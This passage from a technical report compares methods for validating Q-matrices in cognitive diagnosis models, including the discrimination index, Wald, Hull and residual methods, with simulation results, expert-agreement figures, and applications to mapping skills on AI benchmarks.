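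A cut-off of 95% would still expose that omission, but *Reconsidering cutoff points in the general method of empirical Q-matrix validation* concluded from simulations that no single cut-off suits all data. It proposed a formula based on item quality, sample size and test length. For a 32-item test, the formula gives a cut-off of about 91% with strong items and 1,000 test-takers, but only 71% with weak items and 500 test-takers. The row that omits the skill passes the 71% cut-off.

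### The stepwise Wald test

Wenchao Ma and de la Torre added a significance test in *An empirical Q-matrix validation method for the sequential generalized DINA model*. Their method builds each item's row as follows:

1. Start with the single skill that explains the most variance. If it explains more than 95%, stop.
2. Test each remaining skill to see whether adding it makes a statistically significant difference.
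3. Of the skills that do, add the one that gives the row with the highest proportion of variance explained.
4. Test the earlier skills again and remove any that are no longer significant.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the row explains more than 95% of the variance or no further skill is significant.

The Wald test in steps 2 and 4 checks whether success rates are the same with and without the skill. For a row with two skills, the hypothesis that skill 2 is unnecessary means that people with neither skill do as well as people with only skill 2, and people with only skill 1 do as well as people with both. The test statistic grows with the squared differences between these rates and shrinks as the rates become less certain.

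A weak item might require two skills, with people who have both solving it 60% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time. With 500 test-takers, independent skills and known skill profiles, the expected success rates give a statistic of about 10.4 for skill 2. This is above the usual 5% threshold of 5.99, so the method would normally keep the skill. But if 90% of test-takers have both skills or neither, only about 25 people have skill 1 alone. The statistic falls to about 3.8, and the method would often omit skill 2 even though the item requires it.

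The test relies on a large-sample approximation and on the G-DINA model. With small samples, a required skill may fail to reach significance. With very large samples, trivial effects become significant, so the method also has the 95% stopping rule.

### The Hull method

Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing fit and parsimony to improve Q-matrix validation*, wanted to avoid cut-offs altogether. Their Hull method finds the best row with one skill, the best with two, and so on. It then looks for the point where further skills stop improving the fit by much. Each row gets a score:

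st = (gain in fit per extra success rate since the previous row) / (gain in fit per extra success rate in the next row)

Suppose a table has three skills, and the best rows with one, two and three skills explain 60%, 97% and 100% of the variance. Under G-DINA these rows have two, four and eight success rates to estimate. The one-skill row scores (0.60 / 2) / (0.37 / 2), or 1.6, and the two-skill row scores (0.37 / 2) / (0.03 / 4), or about 25, so the method chooses two skills. Before computing the scores, it discards any row that lies below a straight line between two others on a graph of fit against the number of success rates. A second variant replaces the variance explained with a measure of how well the row predicts individual answers.

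The row with every skill has no score because no row comes after it, so the method selects it only if it has discarded all the others. This can matter for a table with only two skills. On item 3 of the virology test, the row with textbook knowledge alone explains 33% of the variance when the skills are independent. That is below the cutoff, so the method discards the row and correctly selects both skills. When the skills are correlated, the same row explains 82%, so the method keeps and selects it, and the omission stays in the table. If the table had a third skill that the item did not require, the row with both required skills would have a score and the method would select it.

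*The Q-Matrix Validation Methods Framework* (Qin and Guo, 2024) describes another method, which uses logistic regression. For each possible row, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the answers to an item from each test-taker's estimated probability of having each skill. The analyst discards regressions with insignificant coefficients, then keeps the row whose regression best balances fit and complexity. Qin and Guo rate the method's performance above the Hull method's under two general models.

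### The residual method

Chiu's 2013 method needs no estimates of slip, guess or profile shares. It compares each test-taker's answers with the ideal responses of every skill profile and assigns the test-taker to the closest profile. For each item it then adds up the squared differences between the actual and ideal responses, which gives the number of mismatches because both are 0 or 1. The method takes the item with the most mismatches, gives it the row that would produce the fewest, and repeats the process until the table stops changing.

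For the item that requires only skill 1, the correct row produces 15 mismatches per 100 test-takers, because five people with the skill fail and ten without it succeed. The row that lists only skill 2 produces 50 mismatches if the skills are independent and 22 in the correlated case.

The method estimates no rates, but it still assumes the all-or-nothing rule, and it has trouble with items that are easy to guess. Suppose an item requires both of two independent skills, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.6. The correct row produces 47.5 mismatches per 100 test-takers. A row with just one of the skills produces 42.5, because some successful guessers now count as people who should succeed. The method would therefore remove a required skill. This could easily happen with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are easy to eliminate.

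### Estimating the whole table

The methods above revise a table that experts have written. An analyst can also estimate all or part of the table from the responses, as *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) proposed. One approach searches for the table with the highest likelihood, with a penalty for complexity. Twenty items and five skills allow about 7 × 10²⁹ tables, so search algorithms examine only a small fraction and may miss the best one.

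Bayesian methods treat entries in the table as unknown and assign them probabilities. In Lawrence DeCarlo's version, the analyst marks the doubtful entries in advance and estimates them along with the slip and guess rates. Terzi and de la Torre object that this is slow and that the analyst has to know where the errors might be. *Uncovering Latent Structures* estimates the entire table, the order in which people acquire the skills, and the DINA model's rates together. Its algorithm repeatedly proposes changes and accepts or rejects them based on how well they fit the responses and the prior assumptions.

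A Bayesian estimate shows how uncertain each entry is, so an expert can treat an entry with a 55% probability of being 1 differently from one with a 99% probability. But these methods depend on the identifiability conditions in the previous section, and someone also has to name the columns if there is no expert table.

### Simulations with planted errors

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers invent a correct Q-matrix, simulate responses from it, and then change some of its entries at random. They apply the method to the altered matrix and count how many of these errors it corrects. Counting how many correct entries it wrongly changes is equally important.

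Nájera and colleagues did this for 144 combinations of conditions, with 500 simulated data sets each. The simulations used four or eight skills, 500 or 1,000 test-takers, and mappings with 0%, 15% or 30% wrong entries. Test-takers with all the required skills succeeded on weak items 60–80% of the time, and those with none succeeded 20–40% of the time. On strong items, the ranges were 80–100% and 0–20%. Each cell below gives the median percentage of wrong entries corrected, followed by the median percentage of right entries made wrong. The Hull figures are for the variant that uses variance explained.

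| Condition | Discrimination index | Stepwise Wald | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 40.0 / 20.0 | 76.6 / 4.5 | 80.0 / 3.5 |
| 15% wrong entries | 40.0 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 4.1 | 81.6 / 3.7 |
| 30% wrong entries | 38.3 / 32.8 | 73.7 / 6.7 | 77.9 / 4.5 |
| Weak items | 28.9 / 18.9 | 52.6 / 7.4 | 42.9 / 4.7 |
| Medium items | 39.0 / 17.8 | 78.6 / 3.9 | 84.2 / 3.3 |
| Strong items | 55.8 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 2.3 | 94.8 / 3.1 |
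| 500 test-takers | 37.0 / 35.6 | 77.9 / 6.2 | 78.9 / 4.6 |
| 1,000 test-takers | 42.1 / 15.6 | 76.3 / 3.1 | 81.1 / 2.5 |
| 4 skills | 75.7 / 5.6 | 68.4 / 5.5 | 78.9 / 3.9 |
| 8 skills | 28.9 / 66.5 | 81.6 / 3.7 | 81.6 / 3.1 |
| 4 items per skill | 36.4 / 17.8 | 65.8 / 3.9 | 65.8 / 3.2 |
| 8 items per skill | 46.1 / 31.2 | 84.4 / 5.1 | 90.9 / 3.7 |
| Unrelated skills | 40.3 / 24.4 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 84.2 / 2.9 |
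| Related skills | 38.9 / 17.8 | 73.7 / 5.0 | 76.3 / 4.0 |

The Wald and Hull methods do well except with weak items or few items per skill. The discrimination index works about as well as they do when there are four skills, but with eight it makes two-thirds of the correct entries wrong. Nájera and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off formula, which came from simulations with five skills and set the cut-off too high for eight.

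The rate of spoiled entries matters a lot because most entries in a typical table are right. A table of 32 items by eight skills, for example, has 256 entries. If 15% of them are wrong, the Hull method, at its overall rates, corrects about 31 of the 38 errors and creates about eight new ones, leaving about 15. If only 2% are wrong, it corrects four of the five errors but creates about nine, which doubles the total. The break-even point is around 4% wrong entries overall, and around 10% for weak items. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different conditions, but they suggest that automatic correction can make a good table worse.

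Terzi and de la Torre compared the delta and residual methods under the DINA model, with five unrelated skills. They counted an item as recovered only if its whole row was right at the end. The table shows the results when 10% of the entries were wrong.

| Items | Test-takers | Test length | Exhaustive delta | Iterative delta | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (slip and guess 0.1) | 1,000 | 30 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
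| Medium (0.2) | 1,000 | 15 | 60% | 86% | 70% |
| Medium (0.2) | 2,000 | 15 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Medium (0.2) | 1,000 | 30 | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Weak (0.3) | 1,000 | 15 | 51% | 64% | 61% |
| Weak (0.3) | 2,000 | 15 | 59% | 67% | 61% |
| Weak (0.3) | 1,000 | 30 | 56% | 81% | 65% |

Doubling the number of items generally helped more than doubling the number of test-takers. The residual method gained nothing from 1,000 more test-takers on the 15-item tests, but with medium items it rose from 70% to 100% when the test had 30 items. This is probably because the method classifies each person from that person's answers alone, so only more items can make the classification more accurate.

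On short tests with weak items, the methods may do little better than leaving the table alone. Their final recovery rates were 51–67%, but planting seven or eight errors in a 15-item table, with at most two per row, leaves 47–73% of the rows intact. The iterative delta method also had an advantage because Terzi and de la Torre chose its cut-off of 0.5 from similar simulations, where average recovery was 92% at 0.5, 52% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.1.

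### Weak items and small samples

Kalkan and Toprak (2023), in *Performance of the Q-Matrix Validation Methods in the DINA Model*, tested a wider range of sample sizes, from 250 to 4,000 test-takers. They reported the share of all entries that were correct after each method made its changes, which reflects both the errors it fixed and the correct entries it made wrong. The figures below are for 20 items and five skills, with 90% of the table's entries correct at the start.

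| Slip and guess | Delta, 250 test-takers | Delta, 1,000 | Delta, 4,000 | Residual, 250 | Residual, 1,000 | Residual, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 96% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 98% | 96% |

Any figure below 90% means the method spoiled more entries than it corrected. With the weakest items in this table and 250 test-takers, the delta method left only 74% of the entries right, so it must have spoiled at least 18% of the entries that had been right. It did not improve on the original mapping even with 1,000 test-takers. The residual method was safer, but it did not improve the mapping with 250 test-takers either.

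Kalkan and Toprak also tried slip and guess rates of 0.5, which give every test-taker a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever their skills. The responses therefore contain no information about the Q-matrix, yet the residual method raised the share of correct entries from 90% to as much as 98%. Something else in the simulation or the software must have caused that improvement, so this condition is best ignored. The results for slip and guess rates of 0.4 may deserve some caution too.

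### Correlated skills and many initial errors

In simulations by Nájera and colleagues, the Hull method's correction rate fell from 84% to 76% when the skills were related. The drop was modest, but the skills were only moderately related, because each varied a good deal apart from the general ability that influenced them all. *Modification Indices for Diagnostic Classification Models* (2020), which studies a way to detect omitted skills, similarly uses a correlation of 0.455 in its simulations. None of these simulations uses a correlation close to the 0.965 between AI models' two abilities on MMLU, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would perform with test-takers whose abilities are so closely related.

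The methods work less well when the table starts with many errors, because they estimate skill profiles from the same table they are checking. If several items are wrongly listed under troubleshooting, the estimate of who can troubleshoot partly reflects something else, and the mistake affects every later comparison. One remedy is to change only one item at a time and refit the model after each change, as Nájera's team did in *Improving Robustness in Q-Matrix Validation Using an Iterative and Dynamic Procedure* (2020). When the table had many errors at the start, this worked better than the alternatives 96.5% of the time.

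Changing the mapping gradually still requires a core of correct items, which the simulations usually include. Nájera and colleagues gave every skill at least two items that required it alone. They introduced errors at random but always left one such item per skill correct. Experts' mistakes may be more systematic. If four of five items labelled "troubleshooting" really test recall, the estimated troubleshooting skill will mostly reflect recall. The one genuine troubleshooting item will then look like the error, and a method that works as intended may relabel it.

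### A skill missing from the table

The methods can only change how items map to skills already included in the mapping. Analysts have to set the number of skills in advance, which Nájera and colleagues call an unsolved limitation. Their simulations always used the right number.

The discrimination index can be very misleading when the table omits a skill. In the earlier example, the item requires only skill 1, and 90% of test-takers have both skills 1 and 2 or neither. The row that names only skill 2 explained 64% of the variance. If the column for skill 1 is replaced with one for an unrelated skill 3, the best available grouping is by skill 2, so the maximum index falls from 0.1225 to 0.0784. The wrong row then explains 100% of that maximum and passes any cut-off.

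The wrong mapping raises the item's own error rates only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.17 for the slip and from 0.20 to 0.27 for the guess. An analyst would probably take these for the rates of an ordinary item.

The methods could confirm a "troubleshooting" label on virology items that mainly require following a long description, if the table has no column for that ability and the two abilities tend to be correlated. To find the missing skill, someone has to think of it and add a column, or notice that answers to certain items are more closely related than the statistical model predicts.

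### Omitted and superfluous skills

Under the DINA model, omitting a required skill and adding a superfluous one both lower δ. With two independent skills, omitting one of two required skills halves δ, and adding a superfluous skill to a single-skill item lowers it by a third. Under G-DINA, omitting a skill reduces the variance that a row explains, but adding a superfluous one never worsens the fit. The number of superfluous skills that remain therefore depends heavily on how strongly the method favors simpler rows.

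The methods also make different errors of their own. Nájera and colleagues counted the errors left in each final table:

| Condition | Wald: omitted | Wald: superfluous | Hull: omitted | Hull: superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 14.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| No planted errors | 7.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Weak items | 20.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 22.8 |
| Strong items | 8.7 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

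The Wald method mostly errs by leaving skills out, whereas the Hull method adds too many when items are weak. With eight skills, the discrimination index left far more unnecessary skills, an average of 252 in tables of 256 or 512 entries.

These tendencies could bias an audit. Someone who suspects that "troubleshooting" items require only recall is looking for superfluous 1s in the troubleshooting column. The Wald method sometimes deletes skills that items do require, so it could falsely support this suspicion. The Hull method might leave some superfluous 1s in place. If both methods suggest the same deletion, the evidence for it is stronger, although they use the same responses and can make the same mistake.

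### Why experts review the changes

For these reasons, the researchers who develop the methods advise against letting software rewrite a table. Nájera and colleagues write that validation methods "should not be blindly trusted" and that they complement expert judgement rather than replace it. A wrong row can still fit the data well if it names a skill that merely accompanies the required one. *Revision Q-matrix in middle school chemistry* warns that revisions based on data alone can have good estimates but depart from the meaning of the subject.

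*The Development of an Instrument for Longitudinal Learning Diagnosis* describes three parallel mathematics tests. In all three versions, software suggested changing the skills listed for item 9, which in one version asked, "Which number minus 7 is equal to −10?" The experts' table listed one skill for the item. The software proposed adding three skills in the first version, a different set of three in the second, and only one in the third. The experts saw that the question did not involve the suggested skills and left its row in the table unchanged. If the item required the extra skills, the suggestions should have agreed better across versions. The repeated flag might still mean that something was unusual about the item, even though the proposed corrections were wrong.

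An analyst's choice of method can also affect the result. The GDINA R package sets the cut-off at 95% by default, and its *Q-matrix validation* help page recommends trying the Wald test, an iterative procedure or a different cut-off if the default suggests too many changes. This is sensible for an exploratory analysis, but an auditor who tries several methods and reports only one could make a table look better or worse than it is. Choosing the method before looking at the results would reduce this risk.

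Researchers commonly treat each suggested change as a reason to reread the item. For *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test, researchers adopted a suggestion only when all three coders agreed, and they changed 2.7% of the table's entries. If the table's true error rate is close to that, automatic correction could well have added more errors than it removed. For its reading test, *Beyond retrofitting* also required support from what students said while solving the item and from a close look at the text.

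The experts in such reviews may share the assumptions that led to the original mistake. They also usually look only at the entries that the software flags, so errors that don't show up in the responses are likely to remain. A second sample can show whether a flag was due to chance. *Measuring students' learning progressions in energy using cognitive diagnostic models* revised its table with half of the data and checked it against the other half. A change that reflects noise will often fail such a check, but one that reflects correlated skills or a missing column will probably pass, because both halves come from the same kind of test-takers.

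## How often experts map items to the wrong skills

In simulations by Nájera and colleagues, automatic correction improved a Q-matrix only when more than about 4% of its entries were initially wrong. Whether correction would help a real test therefore depends on how many mistakes experts make.

Researchers can't directly count how often experts map items to the wrong skills, because the true Q-matrix for a real test is unknown. They can count how often experts disagree and how often a statistical method flags an entry for change, but neither number is an error rate. Experts who agree may share a mistake, and a statistical method may flag a correct entry or miss a wrong one.

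### Experts who coded the same items

Percentage agreement can be high for a trivial reason. Most entries in a typical table are 0, so two people who scatter a few 1s at random will still agree about most of it. Researchers therefore usually report kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person marks a 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two experts each mark a quarter of the entries as 1, C is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.73. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

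*Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) describes a panel of seven experts who mapped the items of a 20-item English reading test for Chinese undergraduates to a list of eight skills, such as inferring a cause or understanding a sentence's literal meaning. The experts trained together, then coded the items separately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.569, which is moderate agreement by the usual convention.

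Of seven experts, four listed causal inference as a skill required by item 6, four listed literal sentence meaning, one listed inferring a word's meaning and one listed inferring the theme. After a discussion, all seven agreed that the item required only the first two skills. By that standard, the experts had originally missed a required skill in six of 14 judgements (43%) and added an unnecessary one in two of 42 (5%). Before the discussion, any two experts had agreed on whether the item required a skill 79% of the time on average, mostly for skills that it did not require.

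The discussions raised the panel's kappa to 0.833, which shows that the experts persuaded one another, but a confident colleague can also talk a panel out of a correct answer. *The Construction and Validation of a Q Matrix* instead used the Delphi technique, in which experts typically answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This may reduce the pressure to follow a dominant colleague, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that the whole panel shares.

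*The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices* (Fan, Bialo and Li, 2026) compared individual experts' mappings with a more thoroughly checked reference table. The table covered 20 multiple-choice reading items and five skills. Li and Suen had built it from expert judgement, response data and students' spoken accounts of how they solved the items. Four experts, all advanced doctoral students with long experience of teaching English, mapped the same items to the skills after a training session.

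The reported comparisons imply that each expert's kappa with the reference table was between 0.42 and 0.63. Of the table's 100 entries, 34 are 1s. If each expert also marked about 34 entries as 1s, each differed from the table on roughly 17 to 26 entries. An outside expert might differ more, because these four experts' judgements seem to have contributed to the table. The four experts did better on comprehension skills than on vocabulary and syntax.

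Agreement can be much higher when people write questions to fit the labels. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents FinCDM, a method for diagnosing AI models' financial knowledge. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor wrote 210 Chinese accounting questions, three for each of 70 concepts such as leases or fixed assets. For each question, the two who had not written it checked whether it matched its concept. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.937.

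The same annotators also labelled 101 existing questions from another benchmark, FinEval. Their agreement, on a different measure, was 0.92 for these questions and 0.99 for their own. The gap is small, but most benchmark audits would resemble the FinEval task, because auditors label questions that someone else wrote for another purpose.

Kuang and colleagues also ran a blind check of the six questions on two of the concepts. Claude 3.5 had failed all six. Five auditing experts named the main concept in each question without seeing its label, and their answers matched the labels in 28 of 30 cases. This is good evidence that the questions are about those concepts. However, the experts named only one concept per question, so the check could not reveal skills missing from the labels.

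FinCDM's diagnoses are sometimes hard to reconcile with the scores. GLM4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and Doubao-256k answered 84%, yet in FinCDM's diagnoses GLM4 has mastered 40 of the 70 concepts and Doubao-256k only 34. GLM4's knowledge may be concentrated in fewer areas, or the statistical model may be wrong, and high agreement about the labels doesn't show which explanation is correct.

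### From agreement to error

Suppose two experts each get a yes-or-no entry wrong with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = (1 − e)² + e²

If the experts are right more often than not, this gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement | Error rate of each expert |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 85% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 11.3% |
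| 75% | 14.6% |

For the panel of seven, a kappa of 0.569 means that any two experts agreed on about 82% to 86% of all entries, if 20% to 30% of the entries were 1s. That implies each expert got 7% to 10% of entries wrong before the discussion.

When two experts disagree about an entry, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, whether or not their errors are independent. If they agree on 90% of entries, their average error rate is at least 5%. There is no similar upper limit, because experts can agree and both be wrong. For example, if a shared misconception makes both wrong on 5% of the entries, and they err independently on the rest, 90% agreement implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time.

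Agreement between coders can be misleading. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the language models ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 coded the reading test with a kappa of 0.97 between them. If their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong on fewer than 1% of the entries. But their kappas with the reference table were only 0.24 and 0.26, so each probably differed from it on about a third of the entries.

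Adding experts quickly removes independent mistakes. If seven experts each err independently on 9% of the entries, the majority will be wrong on about 0.2%. But real mistakes cluster on difficult entries, as on item 6, where the panel split four to three over both required skills. Most of the errors left in a panel's final table are probably shared by many of its members, and agreement statistics can't detect shared errors.

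### Tatsuoka's fraction-subtraction test

The fraction-subtraction data, a standard test case for Q-matrix methods, contain 536 middle school students' answers to 20 items. Even in this narrow area of arithmetic, experts have not settled on a list of skills. Tatsuoka's table lists eight skills, while another version uses four skills for 12 items. Akbay, Terzi and colleagues used state teaching standards to help derive their own list for sixth-grade students.

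One source of disagreement is that students can solve the same item in different ways. For 4⅓ − 2 4/3, Tatsuoka's table lists separating the whole number from the fraction, borrowing from the whole number, and subtracting numerators. A student who rewrites the problem as 13/3 − 10/3 does not need to separate or borrow. The correct list of skills for the item therefore depends on which method students use.

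The eight-skill table also seems inconsistent. For 4 − 1 4/3, it lists simplifying first and then borrowing, among other skills. Simplifying gives 4 − 2⅓, which has the same form as another item, 3 − 2⅕, but the table does not list borrowing for that item. At least one of the two borrowing entries is probably wrong, and a reader can see this without any response data.

De la Torre and Chiu (2015), in *A General Method of Empirical Q-matrix Validation*, call the experts' task largely subjective and use fraction-subtraction data to illustrate their discrimination index. Culpepper (2019), in *Estimating the Cognitive Diagnosis Q Matrix with Expert Knowledge*, estimated a new table from the students' answers. His Bayesian model tests whether each column of the experts' table helps predict a column of the estimated one. He left out the skill "subtract numerators" because the experts had listed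 it for 19 of the 20 items.

A model with seven skills fitted best, although one with six fitted almost as well. For each of the experts' skills, the table below shows the highest probability that it predicts any one of the seven estimated skills. Culpepper counted a skill as supported if this probability was above 50%.

| Experts' skill | Items that list it | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Find a common denominator | 5 | 83% |
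| Convert a whole number to a fraction | 3 | 59% |
| Borrow from the whole number | 8 | 35% |
| Separate a whole number from a fraction | 13 | 9% |
| Simplify before subtracting | 3 | 6% |
| Borrow between columns | 2 | 6% |
| Reduce the answer to its simplest form | 3 | 5% |

By this rule, the answers supported only two of the seven skills. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the other five, because in simulations with 500 test-takers and just three skills, the method picked out exactly the right set of experts' skills in only 41% to 58% of data sets. Culpepper also notes that Xu and Shang, who left three items out of their analysis, did find support for borrowing.

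Some of the new entries are implausible. The estimated skill matching "find a common denominator" also covers 6/7 − 4/7, with a probability that rounds to 100%, although the fractions already share one. Another estimated skill covers items 10 to 20, item 4 and, barely, item 8. These include all the items that supposedly require borrowing, but also 11/8 − 1/8, which doesn't. If the item numbers follow the order in which students took them, this estimated skill might partly reflect tiredness or lack of time.

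The estimate may also have revealed a skill that the experts omitted. One new skill appears only in 2/3 − 2/3 and 3½ − 2 3/2, which both have the answer zero. Culpepper suggests that it could be the ability to identify equivalent fractions. However, identifiability requires at least three items per skill, and two of the other new skills also appear in only two items each, so other tables might explain the answers equally well. Culpepper recommends adding more items of this kind and discussing the results with experts.

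### Proposed changes in other tests

The share of entries a method proposes to change depends on the method and the data as well as on the experts. In the physics test mentioned earlier, the coders accepted changes to 2.7% of the entries. For the seven experts' reading test, the discrimination index flagged entries on three of the 20 items. The experts reread those items and kept all the entries. But the researchers had calculated the index from simulated responses, which can't show what the real items require.

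The experts' table fitted the answers of 1,083 real students poorly. The poor fit shows that something in the model is wrong, but not how many of the table's entries are wrong. The cause could be a single missing skill that affects many items, or an unsuitable rule for combining skills. The experts' table still had the best BIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, of the six tables compared.

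Ma (2014), in *Validation of the Item-Attribute Matrix in TIMSS-Mathematics*, checked skill tables against item difficulty instead. The tables covered 49 items from an international school test and explained 64% to 81% of the variation in difficulty. They also did better than random tables, which is more informative because a regression with many skills and few items will explain a good deal by chance. Features such as a complex question, several steps or a written answer explained more than the mathematical content or the thinking processes. A table can therefore predict difficulty well even if its skill labels contribute little to the prediction.

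### Language models as annotators

Language models can map a test's items to skills in minutes, and several studies have compared their tables with those of experts. Fan and colleagues gave the models the same training materials that the four experts received. The table shows each model's agreement (kappa) with the reference table.

| Developer | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.63 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.42 |
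| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet: 0.33 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 0.26 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.26 | V3.2: 0.21 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT 4.5: 0.24 | ChatGPT 5.2: 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all four experts, but every newer model did worse than its predecessor and all the experts. Outputs can vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All these models are now well behind the best available, which could do better or worse.

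ChatGPT 5.2 did not list vocabulary or syntax for any item. Those two skills account for 16 of the 34 entries marked 1 in the reference table, so this one exclusion produced nearly half of the possible omissions. The model's stated reason was that no item depended on rare words or complex sentences. This is reasonable, because experts may also differ on whether an item "requires" a skill that almost every test-taker has. Defining "requires" more precisely in the instructions would remove some of these disagreements.

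Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, used a 26-item test on heat and temperature. Their table maps the items to common misconceptions rather than skills. The experts marked a link in 76 of its 884 entries. GPT-5's high-confidence links included 41 of those 76, plus 52 that the experts had not marked. The resulting table matched the experts' on 90% of entries, but a table with no links would have matched on 91%. For a table this sparse, percentage agreement alone could make a poor annotator look excellent.

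The researchers then fitted NeuralCDM, a neural cognitive diagnosis model, to the answers of about 614 students. They compared the tables by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-5's best table scored 0.780, against 0.717 for the experts' table. This comparison favors GPT-5 somewhat, because its table was the best of several dozen combinations of model, prompt and confidence level.

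Better prediction does not show that GPT-5's links are more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, found only 14 of the experts' 76 links at high confidence, yet one of its tables also predicted answers better than the experts' table, with an AUC of 0.724. The experts' table may have serious faults, or NeuralCDM may predict answers well even from a rather poor table. Zhang and colleagues say better fit "does not establish cognitive validity" and recommend further expert review.

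Language models can also revise a table using the results of a statistical analysis. *Leveraging LLM Tool Calling for Automating Q-Matrix Construction in Cognitive Diagnosis Analysis* tried this with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a 13-item social anxiety questionnaire with three attributes. The statistical results improved Claude's table slightly, and the final agreement was about as good as a purely statistical method's. This was a fairly easy case, because earlier research had established the questionnaire's structure and it may have been in the models' training data.

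Having experts and language models work together looks promising, but the evidence is limited. In *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, two members of the original panel revised a table that DeepSeek had drafted. The draft listed unnecessary skills for five of the 20 items, including one item to which it assigned six skills. The revised table showed no significant misfit under G-DINA, and its estimated classification accuracy was 71%, compared with 57% for the experts' own table.

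The comparison favoured the team because the researchers had picked DeepSeek's draft for its good fit. The accuracy figures also come from a model that is fitted as if the table were correct, so a wrong table can score well. Experts who review a finished draft may accept doubtful entries they would not have proposed. The same concern applies to SkillEval, whose annotators accepted 83.6% of its skill assignments.

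### From school tests to AI benchmarks

These studies suggest that an expert working alone on a reading test gets roughly 7% to 26% of the entries wrong. The lower figure assumes that the seven experts erred independently, and the upper figure assumes that Li and Suen's table is correct. A panel that discusses its differences probably does better, but none of the studies shows by how much. Automatic correction might therefore improve one expert's first draft but damage a table that a careful panel has already revised.

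Specialist AI benchmarks could have lower error rates than these if their authors write each question to test one clearly defined topic, as Kuang's team did. Broad topics are also easier to recognise than fine distinctions between reading skills. But a topic label is a weaker claim than a full Q-matrix row.

Other differences probably make errors more common in AI benchmarks. Teachers have watched many students solve fraction problems, and researchers can ask students to explain their reasoning. Few people have comparable experience with virology troubleshooting questions, and a small panel from one field may share the same assumptions. Many benchmarks also sort questions only under category headings, so nobody has considered each question and skill separately.

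Experts usually judge which skills a person would need to solve an item, but an AI model may solve it another way, just as a student subtracting mixed numbers may avoid borrowing by converting them to improper fractions. A table matching items to skills can therefore be correct for human test-takers but wrong for AI models. School studies can't show how often this happens, so the error rates they report may be too low for AI benchmarks, even when the experts are equally careful.

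## Skill models fitted to AI capability benchmarks

Public leaderboards record how thousands of AI models answered the same questions, so researchers can now fit skill models to AI benchmarks as well as to school tests. Three recent studies named the skills beforehand, while a fourth looked for capabilities in the scores. Their methods often predict AI models' answers fairly well, but a mapping of questions to skills with many wrong labels could pass most of the tests the studies report.

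*SkillEval* uses items from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (stories that need several steps of reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions such as a word limit). Liu and colleagues studied the hardest MATH problems and used the AI models' answers to revise the Q-matrix. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) diagnosed 35 mathematical abilities. Kearns analysed scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard without using a Q-matrix.

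| Study | AI models | Test | Skills | Origin of the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillEval* | 3,811 | 9,523 items | 100 | Labels from a language model, then clustering |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 items | 28 | Text similarity, revised by the answers |
| *Beyond Scores* | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | Labels from a language model, with expert spot checks |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtask scores | 5 unnamed factors | None |

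The large samples contain less information than their size suggests, because many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few base models. In an earlier study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of 3,862 AI models after removing redundant ones. The leaderboard that Kearns used stopped taking submissions in March 2025, so its data also lack today's strongest AI models.

### How the skills get their names

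To map SkillEval's items to skills, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given each question with the names of its benchmark and subtask, and listed two to four skills. This gave 13,276 different skill descriptions. A second program turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a clustering method grouped the descriptions into 100 skills. The average item requires 1.5 of these skills. The average skill has about 139 items, but 36% have fewer than ten.

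Some groups have names that don't fit all their items. The "Quadratic Formula" group contains 451 items, and the paper prints two as examples, neither of which needs the quadratic formula. One asks where √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, which only requires finding when x² is at least 25. Another group, "Truthfulness of Nested Statements", includes both puzzles about liars and a question about causes.

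Liu and colleagues formed their 28 groups from embeddings of each problem together with its solution, keeping each group within one of MATH's official problem types. Gemini 3 Pro then named the skill that each group seemed to require, and they compared that name with the group's most characteristic words. Each item started with exactly one skill, so any item that needs two was initially missing one.

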